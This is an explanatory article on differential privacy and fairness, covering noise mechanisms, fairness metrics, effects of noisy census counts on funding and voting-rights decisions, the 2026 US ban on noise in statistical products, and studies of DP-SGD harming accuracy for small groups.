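# Fairness under central differential privacy: unequal accuracy losses and impossibility results

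## Central and local differential privacy, and how unfairness is measured

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can reveal about any one person whose data went into it. A computation meets this limit by adding random noise, and the amount depends on how much one person's data could change the result. In the central version, a trusted party holds everyone's raw data, runs the computation and publishes only the noisy output. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017) is the revised journal version of the 2006 conference paper that introduced the definition. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the Census Bureau and large technology companies have used the method.

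Differential privacy adds noise, which makes results less accurate. Since 2019, researchers have compared models trained with and without differential privacy and found that small or unusual groups often lose more accuracy than everyone else. Theorists have also proved that a model cannot guarantee both one strict form of differential privacy and fairness between groups unless it is no more accurate than giving everyone the same answer. Whether a result shows that privacy harms fairness depends heavily on which measure of fairness the researchers chose.

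### The guarantee

Take two datasets that are identical except for one person's record. The standard name for such a pair is neighbouring datasets. Now take a randomised procedure M, which can give different outputs on the same data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

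One person's record can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small extra amount δ. Because D and D′ can swap places, the inequality also limits how far the record can lower that probability. It must hold for every pair of datasets that differ in one person's record, however unusual that person is.

Smaller ε means stronger privacy, but the scale is easy to misread because the guarantee depends on e^ε. The table sets δ to zero. Its last column concerns an observer who initially thinks Alice's record is as likely to be in the data as not, and then sees the output.

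| ε | e^ε | An outcome with probability 1 in 10,000 can rise to at most | The observer's 50% belief can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.718 | 2.7 in 10,000 | 73.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 2,981 in 10,000 | 99.97% |

These are upper bounds, and a real output may reveal far less. Still, at ε = 8 the formal guarantee alone rules out very little.

Papers define "differ in one record" in different ways. Some, including *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025), let neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one person, which also keeps the dataset's size private. Others replace one person with another and keep the size fixed. A replacement is one removal plus one addition, so, as Dwork and colleagues point out, a procedure with ε = 1 under the first convention guarantees only ε = 2 under the second. The probability of a given output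 can then differ between neighbours by a factor of up to 7.4 (e²), rather than 2.7 (e).

Pure differential privacy means δ = 0, and approximate differential privacy allows δ > 0. With δ > 0, a procedure that publishes each person's complete record with probability δ satisfies the inequality even with ε = 0. With 100,000 people and δ = 1/100,000, it exposes one person on average. Practitioners therefore set δ below one divided by the number of people. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) used δ = 1/100,000 for tables of personal records and δ = 1/1,000,000 for larger sets of images.

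Under pure differential privacy, an output that is possible on one dataset must be possible on every neighbouring dataset. It must therefore be possible on every dataset, since we can get from any dataset to any other by changing one person at a time. Approximate differential privacy allows an output that can occur on D but never on a neighbouring dataset D′, as long as its probability is at most δ. This is why the later impossibility proof needs pure differential privacy.

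Differential privacy also limits the influence of groups, a property called group privacy. If two datasets differ in s people, a chain of s neighbouring steps connects them. Each step can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so the whole chain can change it by a factor of at most e^(sε). At ε = 0.1, this bound is about 2.7 for ten people and about 22,000 for a hundred. With approximate privacy, the slack also grows, to s·e^((s−1)ε)·δ, or about 25δ for those ten people. Group privacy protects a family of four nearly as well as one person, but it also means that ten people with an unusual pattern in their data can hardly influence a private model, even if everyone would like the model to learn that pattern.

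Privacy losses add up, so two releases from the same data, each with ε = 1, have a combined ε of at most 2. Later calculations on a private output cannot weaken the guarantee if they do not use the raw data. Each result of such a calculation corresponds to some set of original outputs, and the inequality already covers every such set. But a lender who wants to adjust a private model until two groups have equal approval rates needs to know those rates, and computing them from the raw records adds to the privacy loss.

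Differential privacy does not hide facts about populations. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, a smoker. An observer who knows she smokes, and who learns from a differentially private study that smoking is associated with lung disease, will conclude that she is at high risk. The observer would have reached the same conclusion if Alice had stayed out of the study, so her privacy, in this sense, is intact.

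### Sensitivity and noise

The amount of noise needed depends partly on the sensitivity Δ of the quantity to be published, which is the largest change that one person's record can cause in it, over all neighbouring datasets. Adding or removing a person changes a count by at most 1, so a count has sensitivity 1. A sum of incomes has no finite sensitivity unless the incomes are capped.

The Laplace mechanism adds noise from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, with density proportional to e^(−|x|/b). The scale b is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person's data can change the true answer. Such a change shifts the noise curve sideways by at most Δ, which changes the curve's height at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b). With b = Δ/ε, that factor is e^ε, which is the bound that pure differential privacy requires.

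For a count at ε = 0.1, the noise has scale 10 and a 5% chance of exceeding 30 in either direction. The noise does not depend on the size of the count, so an error of 30 is as likely in a hamlet of 40, where it ruins the count, as in a town of 40,000, where it hardly matters.

Gaussian noise gives only approximate differential privacy. The usual formula for its variance is 2Δ² ln(1.25/δ)/ε², where Δ is the sensitivity. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) gives the formula for Δ = 1. It is valid for ε below 1. For larger values, *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (2026) restates an exact condition by Balle and Wang. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 1/100,000, the standard deviation for a single count is about 9.7, against 2.8 for Laplace noise, so Gaussian noise is a poor choice for releasing one number.

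Gaussian noise works better than Laplace noise when the output is a long list of numbers. Laplace noise is scaled to L1 sensitivity, the sum of the absolute changes across the list, and Gaussian noise to L2 sensitivity, the straight-line length of the change, which is often much smaller, as *Solo* (2021) notes. If one person can change each of 10,000 numbers by 1, the L1 sensitivity is 10,000 and the L2 sensitivity is 100. At ε = 0.5, each number then needs Laplace noise of scale 20,000 or Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 970. Models have thousands or billions of parameters, so DP-SGD, the usual algorithm for training them privately, adds Gaussian noise.

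### Who holds the raw data

Everything so far assumes a curator, a single party that collects the true records and that everyone trusts. Differential privacy protects only the curator's output. NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* stresses that the guarantee does not help if someone breaks into the curator's server.

The local model removes the curator. Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *What Can We Learn Privately?*, set the two models side by side: in the local one, people keep their own data and pass it through a randomising step before anyone else receives it. The inequality then applies to that step. In the form that Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, use, for any two values v and v′ that a person might have, and any report y,

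Pr[report y, given v] ≤ e^ε · Pr[report y, given v′]

Local differential privacy is defined by comparing two possible answers from one person, rather than two neighbouring datasets. The oldest local method is randomised response, a survey technique in which people sometimes deliberately give a false answer. Because every person adds noise, the total noise is much larger than when a curator adds it once, so results are less accurate at the same ε.

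### Four ways to compare two groups

Fairness between groups has many formal definitions, and they conflict. For example, a lender might have to approve or refuse 100 applicants from each of two groups. The figures here are invented, and we assume we know who would repay, which no lender knows in advance.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and the lender approves | 54 | 36 |
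| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Would default, and the lender approves | 6 | 24 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 60% |
| True positive rate (approvals among those who would repay) | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate (approvals among those who would default) | 15% | 40% |
| Accuracy (correct decisions among all) | 88% | 72% |

Accuracy parity requires the model to be equally accurate for every group. This lender fails by 16 points.

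Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive decisions in every group, regardless of the applicants' merits. The lender satisfies it by approving 60 people in each group, but 24 of the 60 loans in group B go to people who will default, compared with 6 of 60 in group A. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) criticize demographic parity for allowing this kind of disparity. They also object that it can rule out a perfect lender, which in this example would approve 60 people in group A and 40 in group B.

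Hardt and colleagues proposed two replacements. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, meaning that people who merit a positive decision receive it at the same rate in every group. The lender satisfies this rule because it approves 90% of such applicants in both groups. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. The lender violates this rule because its false positive rates are 15% and 40%. A perfect predictor satisfies both rules.

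A very inaccurate classifier can also satisfy three of the four rules. A lender who refuses everybody has approval, true positive and false positive rates of zero in both groups, and fails only accuracy parity, with accuracy of 40% in one group and 60% in the other. A theorem about privacy and fairness therefore has to require some minimum accuracy as well, because otherwise refusing everybody would satisfy those three rules trivially.

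Empirical studies usually report the size of the gap rather than whether a rule holds exactly, and they define the gap in different ways. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh define an equalized odds gap as the larger of the two differences, which is 25 points in the table. They also define a mean version that averages the two, which is 12.5 points.

All four rules compare groups. Individual fairness instead requires that similar people be treated similarly, and differential privacy is formally a special case of it, with datasets in the place of people. In *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks*, Fioretto, Tran and colleagues (2022) count this relationship among the results in which privacy and fairness are aligned. The relationship has no bearing on whether two groups have equal error rates.

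### Three meanings of "less fair"

Even with the measure fixed, "privacy makes the model less fair" can stand for any of three claims:

- Unequal privacy cost: one group loses more accuracy than another when private training replaces ordinary training.
- A wider gap: the private model treats the groups less equally than the non-private model did.
- A broken parity rule: the private model violates, say, equal opportunity, whatever the non-private model did.

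Suppose groups A and B each have 100 loan applicants, 50 of whom would repay. The non-private model approves 42 repayers and 8 defaulters in group A, and 45 repayers and 5 defaulters in group B. The private model approves 40 repayers and 10 defaulters in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, non-private model | 84% | 90% |
| Accuracy, private model | 80% | 80% |
| Privacy cost | 4 points | 10 points |

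Group B loses two and a half times as much accuracy to privacy as group A, yet the private model satisfies all four parity rules exactly, and the accuracy gap has closed from 6 points to zero. Groups can also lose the same amount of accuracy while remaining unequal. If the private model has the accuracies in the earlier table, 88% and 72%, and the non-private model scored 90% and 74%, then each group loses 2 points to privacy, and accuracy parity fails by 16 points in both models.

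For accuracy, arithmetic connects the first two claims, because the gap between groups with privacy equals the gap without it plus the difference in how much accuracy each group loses. The gap therefore widens if the group that loses more already had lower accuracy. If that group had higher accuracy, the gap shrinks at first and can then reopen in the other direction. No such identity links accuracy losses to approval rates or true positive rates.

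Theoretical work usually measures the first claim by excessive risk. For a group a this is

R(a) = E[loss of the private model on a] − loss of the non-private model on a

where the average is over the randomness of private training. *Differentially Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens* (2021) calls a private model fair when every group's excessive risk equals that of the population as a whole. If a group's loss rises by 0.15 and the population's by 0.05, the gap is 0.10. Loss is the quantity that training minimises, and it is not the same thing as accuracy: a model can become less confident, and its loss can rise, without a single decision changing.

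Papers easily conflate different claims about privacy and fairness. A short review in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) lists three within a few lines: privacy amplifies disparities for groups near the decision boundary, exact fairness is impossible under privacy, and the difference in fairness between private and non-private models shrinks as data grows. The impossibility result is about a parity rule, while the theorem about growing data is about the difference between two models and can hold even when both are badly unfair.

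Experiments confirm that the choice of measure can change whether private training appears to increase unfairness. Demelius and colleagues trained neural networks with DP-SGD at ε = 5 on six datasets and compared each with a non-private network that had the same settings. Overall accuracy fell on all six. On Compas, where the task is to predict re-arrest, the accuracy gap between men and women grew significantly, but the gaps in acceptance rate and equalized odds did not. On ACSEmployment, where the task is to predict employment, the gaps in acceptance rate and equalized odds between people with and without difficulty seeing grew, but the accuracy gap did not.

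The Compas result is probably partly due to the private model giving every case the negative answer, which makes acceptance rates equal by default. That would also explain why Demelius and colleagues mark one other measure on Compas as undefined. When they instead chose the private model by the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks cases, the acceptance-rate and equalized-odds gaps on Compas grew as well.

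## How noise in published counts shifts money and rights between groups

The same amount of Laplace noise distorts a small count proportionally more than a large one, and this can change who receives money or rights. Suppose an agency publishes each school district's number of poor children at ε = 0.1. The average absolute error is 10, which is 20% of a count of 50 and 0.2% of a count of 5,000.

How much the error matters depends on the rule that uses the count. Suppose a district qualifies for a benefit if it has at least 50 poor children, and it has 60. With Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, the noise has scale 10, and the district loses the benefit when the noise falls below −10, which happens with probability ½e^(−1), or about 18%. At ε = 1 the scale is 1, and the probability falls to ½e^(−10), or about one in 44,000 releases.

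If all the counts are 100 times larger, so that the threshold is 5,000 and the district has 6,000 poor children, the district is still 20% above the threshold. At ε = 0.1, it would lose the benefit only if the error were −1,000 or lower, which practically never happens. Noise can also give the benefit to districts that don't qualify. At the same ε, a district with 40 poor children and a threshold of 50 gets it 18% of the time.

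### Voting rights near a threshold

Section 203 of the US Voting Rights Act uses thresholds of this kind. It requires a county or town to provide ballots and other election materials in a minority language if more than 10,000 or more than 5% of its voting-age citizens speak that language and have limited English. More than 1.31% of this group must also have less than a fifth-grade education.

Pujol, McKenna and colleagues simulated the effect of noise on these decisions in *Fair Decision Making Using Privacy-Protected Data* (2019). They used the 2016 figures for the Hispanic language group as the true values for 5,180 places, 175 of which qualified. They then added noise 1,000 times at each value of ε and applied the legal rule to the noisy counts. They compared the Laplace mechanism with DAWA, an algorithm that groups neighbouring entries with similar counts, adds noise to each group's total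 and divides the result evenly within the group. The table covers the 175 qualifying places.

| ε | Laplace: places that kept the benefit in over 95% of runs | Laplace: worst-served place kept it in | DAWA: places that kept the benefit in over 95% of runs | DAWA: worst-served place kept it in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | over 95% of runs | 99% | under 25% of runs |
| 1 | 92% | 55% | 87% | under 25% |
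| 0.1 | 74% | about 37% | 61% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 33% | about 37% | 22% | 0% |

At ε = 0.1 with Laplace noise, Maricopa County, Arizona, with over 4 million people, kept the benefit in every run, while Knox County, Texas, with fewer than 4,000, kept it in 63% of runs. Both counties received noise of the same scale, but Knox was closer to the threshold in number of people, as small places tend to be.

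DAWA's results show that average error is not enough to judge a privacy algorithm. At ε = 0.01, its counts were 30% more accurate overall than the Laplace counts, but a few qualifying places lost the benefit in every run because DAWA averaged their counts with those of neighbours that did not qualify.

A single threshold cannot produce a figure as low as 37%. Laplace noise is as likely to be positive as negative, so a place above one threshold stays above it at least half the time. Fioretto, Tran and Van Hentenryck (2021), in *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens*, analysed rules that join several conditions. Suppose noise flips each of two conditions independently with probability 30%. If a rule requires both, a place that meets both wrongly fails with probability 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.09 = 51%. A place that meets neither wrongly passes only if both flip, which has a probability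 of 9%. Rules joined by "and" therefore most often misclassify the places that qualify, while rules joined by "or" most often misclassify the places that meet neither condition. In Section 203 the conditions share a count, so independence is only an approximation.

Noise has an especially large effect on percentage-based conditions in small places. Fioretto and colleagues compare two Texas counties where the relevant percentage is 5%. In Loving County that is 4 people out of 80, and in Terrell County it is 30 out of 600. An error of 10 in the count of 4 or 30 changes Loving's percentage by 12.5 points and Terrell's by 1.7.

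An agency can also change the decision rule and leave the noisy counts alone. Pujol and colleagues used the noisy counts to estimate the probability that a place truly qualifies, and granted the benefit whenever this probability passed a chosen cut-off. At ε = 1, the ordinary rule wrongly included 334 places on average, nearly twice the number that truly qualify. A lower cut-off raised the rate of correct inclusion for the worst-served place from about 54% to 80%, but it also raised the number of wrongly included places to 870. Those places would have to pay for election materials that the law does not require of them. Whether this is a good trade depends on how we weigh their costs against the needs of voters who would otherwise get no ballot they can read. The method also requires noise with a known distribution, so it works with Laplace noise but not with DAWA.

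### Negative counts and fixed budgets

Noise can push a small count below zero. Agencies and researchers often replace negative results with zero, because a real count can't be negative. This reduces only downward errors, so it raises the average published count.

The size of the bias is easy to derive. For a true count c and noise of scale b, the noisy count is negative with probability ½e^(−c/b). When it is negative, it is b below zero on average, because an exponential tail has the same shape wherever we cut it. Setting negative results to zero therefore adds

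(b/2) · e^(−c/b)

to the average. At ε = 0.1 a true count of 5 comes out as about 8 on average, and a count of 50 as 50.03.

If every district received a fixed sum per child, this bias would cost the government money, but no district would lose by it. With a fixed budget, the extra money for small districts comes from large ones. Suppose the government divides $1 million in proportion to the number of poor children in each district, and 100 districts have 5 each while one has 500. The large district should get $500,000 and each small one $5,000. With noise at ε = 0.1 and negative counts set to zero, the large district gets about $386,000 on average and each small one about $6,100.

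These are averages over many hypothetical releases, but the agency publishes only one. In any single release, about 30% of the small districts have a noisy count of zero and get nothing, while others get several times what they are due. The small districts gain as a group at the large district's expense, but each faces far more risk, and an average gain does not help a school pay its teachers in a year when it receives no money.

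Pujol and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of Title I, the US programme that gives school districts money for disadvantaged children. Its basic grants totalled about $6.5 billion in 2015, and each district's share depends on its number of eligible children, weighted by its state's spending per pupil. They used counts of children eligible for free school lunches as a stand-in for the Title I counts, and focused on 888 districts in Michigan and 74 in Florida.

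In Michigan, with Laplace noise, the largest districts lost 0.05% of their money at ε = 0.1 and 50% at ε = 0.001. The researchers report that the smallest districts gained by factors of 10 and 500, respectively. The direction is right, but both factors look too high. The researchers give 8 children as the smallest Michigan count, and for such a district the formula above allows a factor of at most 1.3 at ε = 0.1 and 63 at ε = 0.001. In Florida, where the smallest district had 49 eligible children, the noise had little effect at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.001, it shifted money in the same direction as in Michigan, but less.

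DAWA again did worse than Laplace noise. At ε = 0.001, DAWA gave some Michigan districts only a tenth of what they were due, whereas every district received at least 48% with Laplace noise. Under DAWA, 381 of the 888 districts also belonged to at least one pair in which the district with more eligible children could expect less money than the one with fewer. Pujol and colleagues show that Laplace noise cannot cause such reversals on average.

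No differentially private algorithm can remove all of these errors. By group privacy, at ε = 0.001, the probability of any output differs by at most a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, between two datasets that differ by 500 children. The algorithm therefore cannot reliably tell a district with 8 eligible children from one with 508, so it cannot reliably allocate the right amount of money to both.

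The government could instead spend more to protect districts from losses. Pujol and colleagues designed an allocation that gives every district at least its true amount with 95% probability. It needed a budget 8.2% larger at ε = 0.1 and 5.7 times as large at ε = 0.001.

### Formulas that curve

Setting negative counts to zero biases allocations, but Fioretto and colleagues proved that noise averaging zero can also bias them if the allocation formula is nonlinear.

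A grant of $100 per child is linear in the number of children, so an error of +10 children adds $1,000, an error of −10 removes $1,000, and the two cancel. Dividing a fixed $1 million among all children in a state is not linear in the total, so errors that cancel in the total can still change the average payment. If the state has 1,000 children, the payment should be $1,000 per child. A noisy total of 800 raises it to $1,250, and a noisy total of 1,200 lowers it to $833, for an average of $1,042.

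In general, write P for one district's allocation as a function of all the published counts. If each count receives independent noise with average zero, then

average allocation − true allocation ≈ ½ · (variance of the noise) · (curvature of P)

where the curvature is the sum of P's second derivatives, one for each count. A straight-line formula has none, so it produces no bias. If the curvature is the same for every district, all districts have the same bias, and this is what Fioretto and colleagues call a fair mechanism. Wherever the curvature differs between districts, so does the bias. The result is an approximation that ignores higher-order terms, and it applies only to smooth formulas, so thresholds need the separate analysis above.

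The Title I formula curves because each district's count is divided by the total. If every child has the same weight, the expression that Fioretto and colleagues derive for its curvature simplifies, and the bias in district i's share is about

2b² · n · (xᵢ − x̄) / Z³

where n is the number of districts, xᵢ the district's count, x̄ the average count and Z the total. Districts above the average size gain and districts below it lose, the opposite of what happens when negative counts become zero. In the invented example, curvature alone would raise the large district's share from 50% to about 51%, whereas setting negative counts to zero cuts it to about 39%. Zeroing dominates when many counts are small relative to the noise. When every count is large, it hardly matters, and the much smaller effect of curvature is what remains.

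In their simulation of Title I in New York, Fioretto and colleagues found that small districts generally received too much money and large ones too little, by as much as $42,000. They attribute the small districts' gains to replacing negative counts with zero.

Their main remedy is to publish the total separately, using half of ε for it and half for the district counts. The agency then treats the published total as fixed, so each grant is a linear function of the district's own count. In their simulations, this removed almost all of the difference in bias between districts with little change in average error, but the grants may not add up to the budget. Adding noise directly to the finished grants also avoids the bias, but the errors were so large that the method was rarely usable. It also would not suit a statistical agency, which publishes one set of counts for thousands of uses.

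When a formula rounds its results, noise can make average outcomes fairer. Pujol and colleagues simulated the allocation of 543 seats in the lower house of India's parliament among 35 states and territories, using 1971 populations. Without noise, a state whose exact share is 2.4 seats always gets 2. With noise it sometimes gets 3, so its average moves closer to 2.4. For ε between about 0.0000014 and 0.00038, the average seats per state were closer to the exact shares than without noise. But a real parliament's seats are allocated once, not averaged over many draws, and the gap between the most and least favoured states within a single allocation widened as ε fell.

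### Synthetic data

An agency can also publish synthetic data, which are artificial records drawn from a model of the real ones that analysts can use in their place. The agency then applies differential privacy when it fits the model. Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, tested three such models and found that whether small groups make up a larger or smaller share of the synthetic data than of the real data depends on the model.

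PrivBayes adds Laplace noise to tables of counts, sets negative results to zero and rescales the tables to proportions. This mechanism has the same effect here as in school funding. On a table of US adults in which 24% belong to the smaller of two income classes, and on Texas hospital records in which 19.5% of stays lasted a week or longer, a smaller ε made the two classes more equal in size. It also made the numbers of men and women more equal when the researchers had made one sex rare. Ganev and colleagues call this a Robin Hood effect.

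PATE-GAN did the opposite. It trains several "teacher" networks, each on a separate slice of the real data, and adds noise to their votes on whether an artificial record looks real. As ε fell, the smaller class usually shrank further, which Ganev and colleagues call a Matthew effect. At almost every value of ε, PATE-GAN produced hardly any records of the rarer sex when that sex made up less than 10% of the income data or 25% of the hospital data. DP-WGAN, which is trained with DP-SGD, kept the two classes in proportion when ε was above 0.1 but was less reliable on data with many classes.

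Some of the failures came from the generator itself. When the researchers cut the number of eights in a set of handwritten digit images to a tenth of the largest class, PATE-GAN generated no eights, even without privacy noise. Comparing the private output only with the real data would have made differential privacy look responsible for this failure.

Equal group sizes did not bring equal accuracy. Ganev and colleagues trained classifiers on the synthetic records and tested them on real ones. The smaller group usually lost more accuracy, whether the generator had enlarged or shrunk it. We should expect this of enlarged groups if their extra records come from noise, because those records add no information about the group. When the researchers split people by age, sex and race at once, nearly every subgroup lost accuracy, and the results for the smallest were the most erratic.

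Group size also mattered a lot when they trained private classifiers directly on the real income data. When women made up half of the records, they lost more accuracy to privacy than men only at ε = 0.1 or below. When women made up 5%, they lost more at ε = 10 or below, and at 1% they lost more even at ε = 100. Without privacy, the classifiers were more accurate for women, so at first their extra loss narrowed the gap between the sexes.

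PATE-GAN also introduced an error that comparing group sizes would not reveal. The researchers had balanced the real records so that sex had no connection with income or length of hospital stay, but at ε = 0.1 and below, PATE-GAN's synthetic records showed one. An analyst using those records could report a difference between men and women that does not exist in the real data.

### The US census

The US Census Bureau publishes the counts that many of these formulas use. From 1990 to 2010 it protected the census mainly by swapping some attributes between records. According to the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the Bureau then found that outsiders could reconstruct individual records from the published tables. It chose differential privacy for the 2020 census because this method kept the data more useful than the others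 that prevented the attack. The 2020 figures were still less accurate than those for 2010.

The simulations by Pujol and colleagues are only indirect evidence about small populations in the 2020 census, because the researchers ran them before the count, with general-purpose algorithms and values of ε they chose themselves. The simulations show that noise can harm small places, but they do not measure the error in the published 2020 figures. The older figures contain errors too, so they are not an exact standard for comparison. Pujol and colleagues point out that users could not check the earlier methods for bias, whereas an agency can publish the distribution of Laplace noise and let users correct for it.

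On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce, in *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), banned noise of any kind from all statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order makes coarsening, or publishing less precise categories such as a state instead of a county, the preferred method. It allows suppression, or withholding figures, only as a last resort. The order gives no reason, but the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) reports that Census Bureau officials have since argued publicly that noise erodes trust because advanced techniques are hard to explain.

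Under the ban, a small community of, say, 40 people would no longer get a noisy count that may be off by 10, but coarsening or suppression may leave it with no figure of its own. The Georgetown University Center for Children and Families (2026) raised this concern about statistics on race and ethnicity in *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data*. In the Population Association of America's *Statement on Commerce’s Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), five organisations of researchers and data users predicted less privacy, less usable data, or both.

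By August the Bureau was defending the policy in public. Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that its leaders told a conference of statisticians that they were not discontinuing any data products. However, Talking Points Memo reported in *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* that officials conceded the ban would make some data impossible to publish. Both statements can be true if the Bureau keeps a product but publishes fewer or coarser tables for it. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* reports that the order has indefinitely delayed the American Community Survey, a major source of local statistics.

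## What happens to different groups when a model is trained with DP-SGD

Training a neural network with DP-SGD usually involves adding noise thousands of times, whereas an agency that publishes counts adds noise once, to the finished table. In 2019, researchers found that DP-SGD reduced accuracy far more for a rare class of images than for a common one, and later experiments have repeated that result. When the groups are men and women, or patients of different races, the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the data and on how well the researchers tuned the training.

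### How DP-SGD works

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, in many small steps. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of examples. The gradient has one number per parameter and gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The algorithm then moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. Nothing limits the size of an example's gradient, so an unusual example can have a very large effect on the model.

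DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, sets a limit and covers what remains with noise. Each step goes as follows:

1. Sample a batch. Each example enters it with a small probability, such as 256 in 60,000.
2. Compute a separate gradient for every example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than the clipping bound C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is.
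4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise to every number in the sum, with standard deviation zC. The factor z is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by the batch size and move the parameters in the opposite direction.
7. Add the step's privacy loss to the running total.

In one line, the update is

θ_new = θ_old − (η/b) · [ Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + N(0, z²C²I) ]

where θ is the list of parameters, η the learning rate (which sets the size of each step), b the batch size, gᵢ the gradient of example i and ‖gᵢ‖ its length. The last term is independent Gaussian noise for each parameter. Because of the clipping, adding or removing one person changes the sum by at most C, so the sum has L2 sensitivity C and the Gaussian mechanism applies.

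The noise is large compared with the gradients. In the digit experiment described below, C was 1, z was 0.8, the batch size was 256 and the model had 431,000 parameters. The sum of the clipped gradients therefore had a length of at most 256, while the noise typically had a length of about 525 (0.8 × √431,000). The model still learns because the noise points in a new random direction at each of roughly 13,000 steps and largely cancels out, while the gradients tend to point in similar directions from one step to the next.

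Every step uses the raw data and adds to the privacy loss, but summing a separate ε for each step would greatly overstate the total. Abadi and colleagues therefore devised a tighter method of accounting, which also takes credit for the fact that any one person is missing from most batches. As a rough guide, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, give

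ε ≈ b√T / (zN)

for T steps on N examples. The formula is better for proportions than for amounts: it gives about 0.6 for the digit experiment, where the full accounting gave 6.23. But it does show that ε doubles with twice the batch size or four times as many steps, and halves with twice as much data.

### The rare digit

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, started this line of research with an experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They cut the number of eights from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. They then trained a small network for 60 epochs (passes over the data) and compared its accuracy on eights with its accuracy on twos, which the network seldom confuses with eights.

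Compared with training without privacy, DP-SGD at ε = 6.23 reduced the network's accuracy from 97% to 77% on eights and from 99% to 98% on twos. The private model's best overall accuracy, 97.5%, does not show this difference.

The researchers also tested clipping and noise separately. Accuracy on eights was 93% with either one alone, a loss of 4 points. If the two effects simply added up, using both would lower accuracy by 8 points. Most of the 20-point loss therefore comes from combining them, and the next section explains why.

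The accuracy gap between the two digits was at least 20 points at every ε tested, compared with less than 3 points without privacy. Larger batches narrowed the gap but raised ε, and longer training used more of the privacy budget without closing the gap. One limitation is that the eights were hard to classify as well as rare, because the researchers chose the digit that the non-private network misclassified most often.

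### Faces, tweets, species and words

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar patterns in four larger tasks, though each test has complications of its own.

- Faces: They trained a network to classify gender on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. Private training cost more accuracy on the darker-skinned faces. These came from a different collection of photographs, however, so the test cannot fully separate skin colour from other differences between the collections. In a second test, on age, they divided people into 72 groups by age, gender and skin colour. The groups with the lowest accuracy before privacy tended to lose the most.
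- Tweets: The task was to tell positive from negative tweets, with 60,000 in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. At ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99, the models still classified the first group almost perfectly but lost much more accuracy on the second. To get the private models to learn at all in reasonable time, the researchers had added an emoji that hinted at the answer to 90% of the tweets, so this was an artificially easy task.
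- Species: On 60,000 photographs of plants and animals at ε = 4.67, the private model nearly matched the ordinary one on the large classes and did much worse on the small ones. Reptiles were an exception. They were relatively rare, yet both models recognised them well.
- Next words: Here 80,000 Reddit users jointly trained a model to predict the next word in a post, and the algorithm clipped each user's whole contribution. The private model did worse for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, about the same for those with large vocabularies, and much better for those with tiny ones. The noise was too small to keep ε under 10, the researchers' limit elsewhere.

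The reptile result shows that rarity alone does not determine which groups lose accuracy. In the Reddit result, private training favoured users who mostly post emojis and symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single, easily predicted placeholder.

### The minority does not always lose more

If rarity caused the harm, the harm should grow steadily as a group shrinks. In *Neither Private Nor Fair*, Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2020) tested this by training networks to detect smiles in 30,000 celebrity photographs, half of them of smiling people, and varying the share of men from 30% down to 0.1%. With 30% men, private training increased the accuracy gap between women and men by about 5 points at both ε = 16.2 and ε = 4.98. With 0.1% men (30 photographs), the gap reached 19 points at ε = 16.2 and 52 points at the stricter ε = 4.98.

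The researchers conclude that even a mild imbalance and a loose privacy guarantee can cause unequal harm. But they also report that the share of men made little difference until it fell to 0.1%. Cutting it from 30% to 1% hardly changed the gap between men and women, so something other than the number of men probably explains much of that gap. A test with equal numbers of men and women would have settled this, but the researchers did not run one.

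The strictest privacy setting, ε = 1.15, mostly gave a smaller gap between groups than the looser ones. Farrand and colleagues suggest that the noise made the model nearly random, so its results were more similar across groups. When women made up 90% of the photographs, overall accuracy at this setting was 71%, compared with 92% without privacy and 50% for random guessing.

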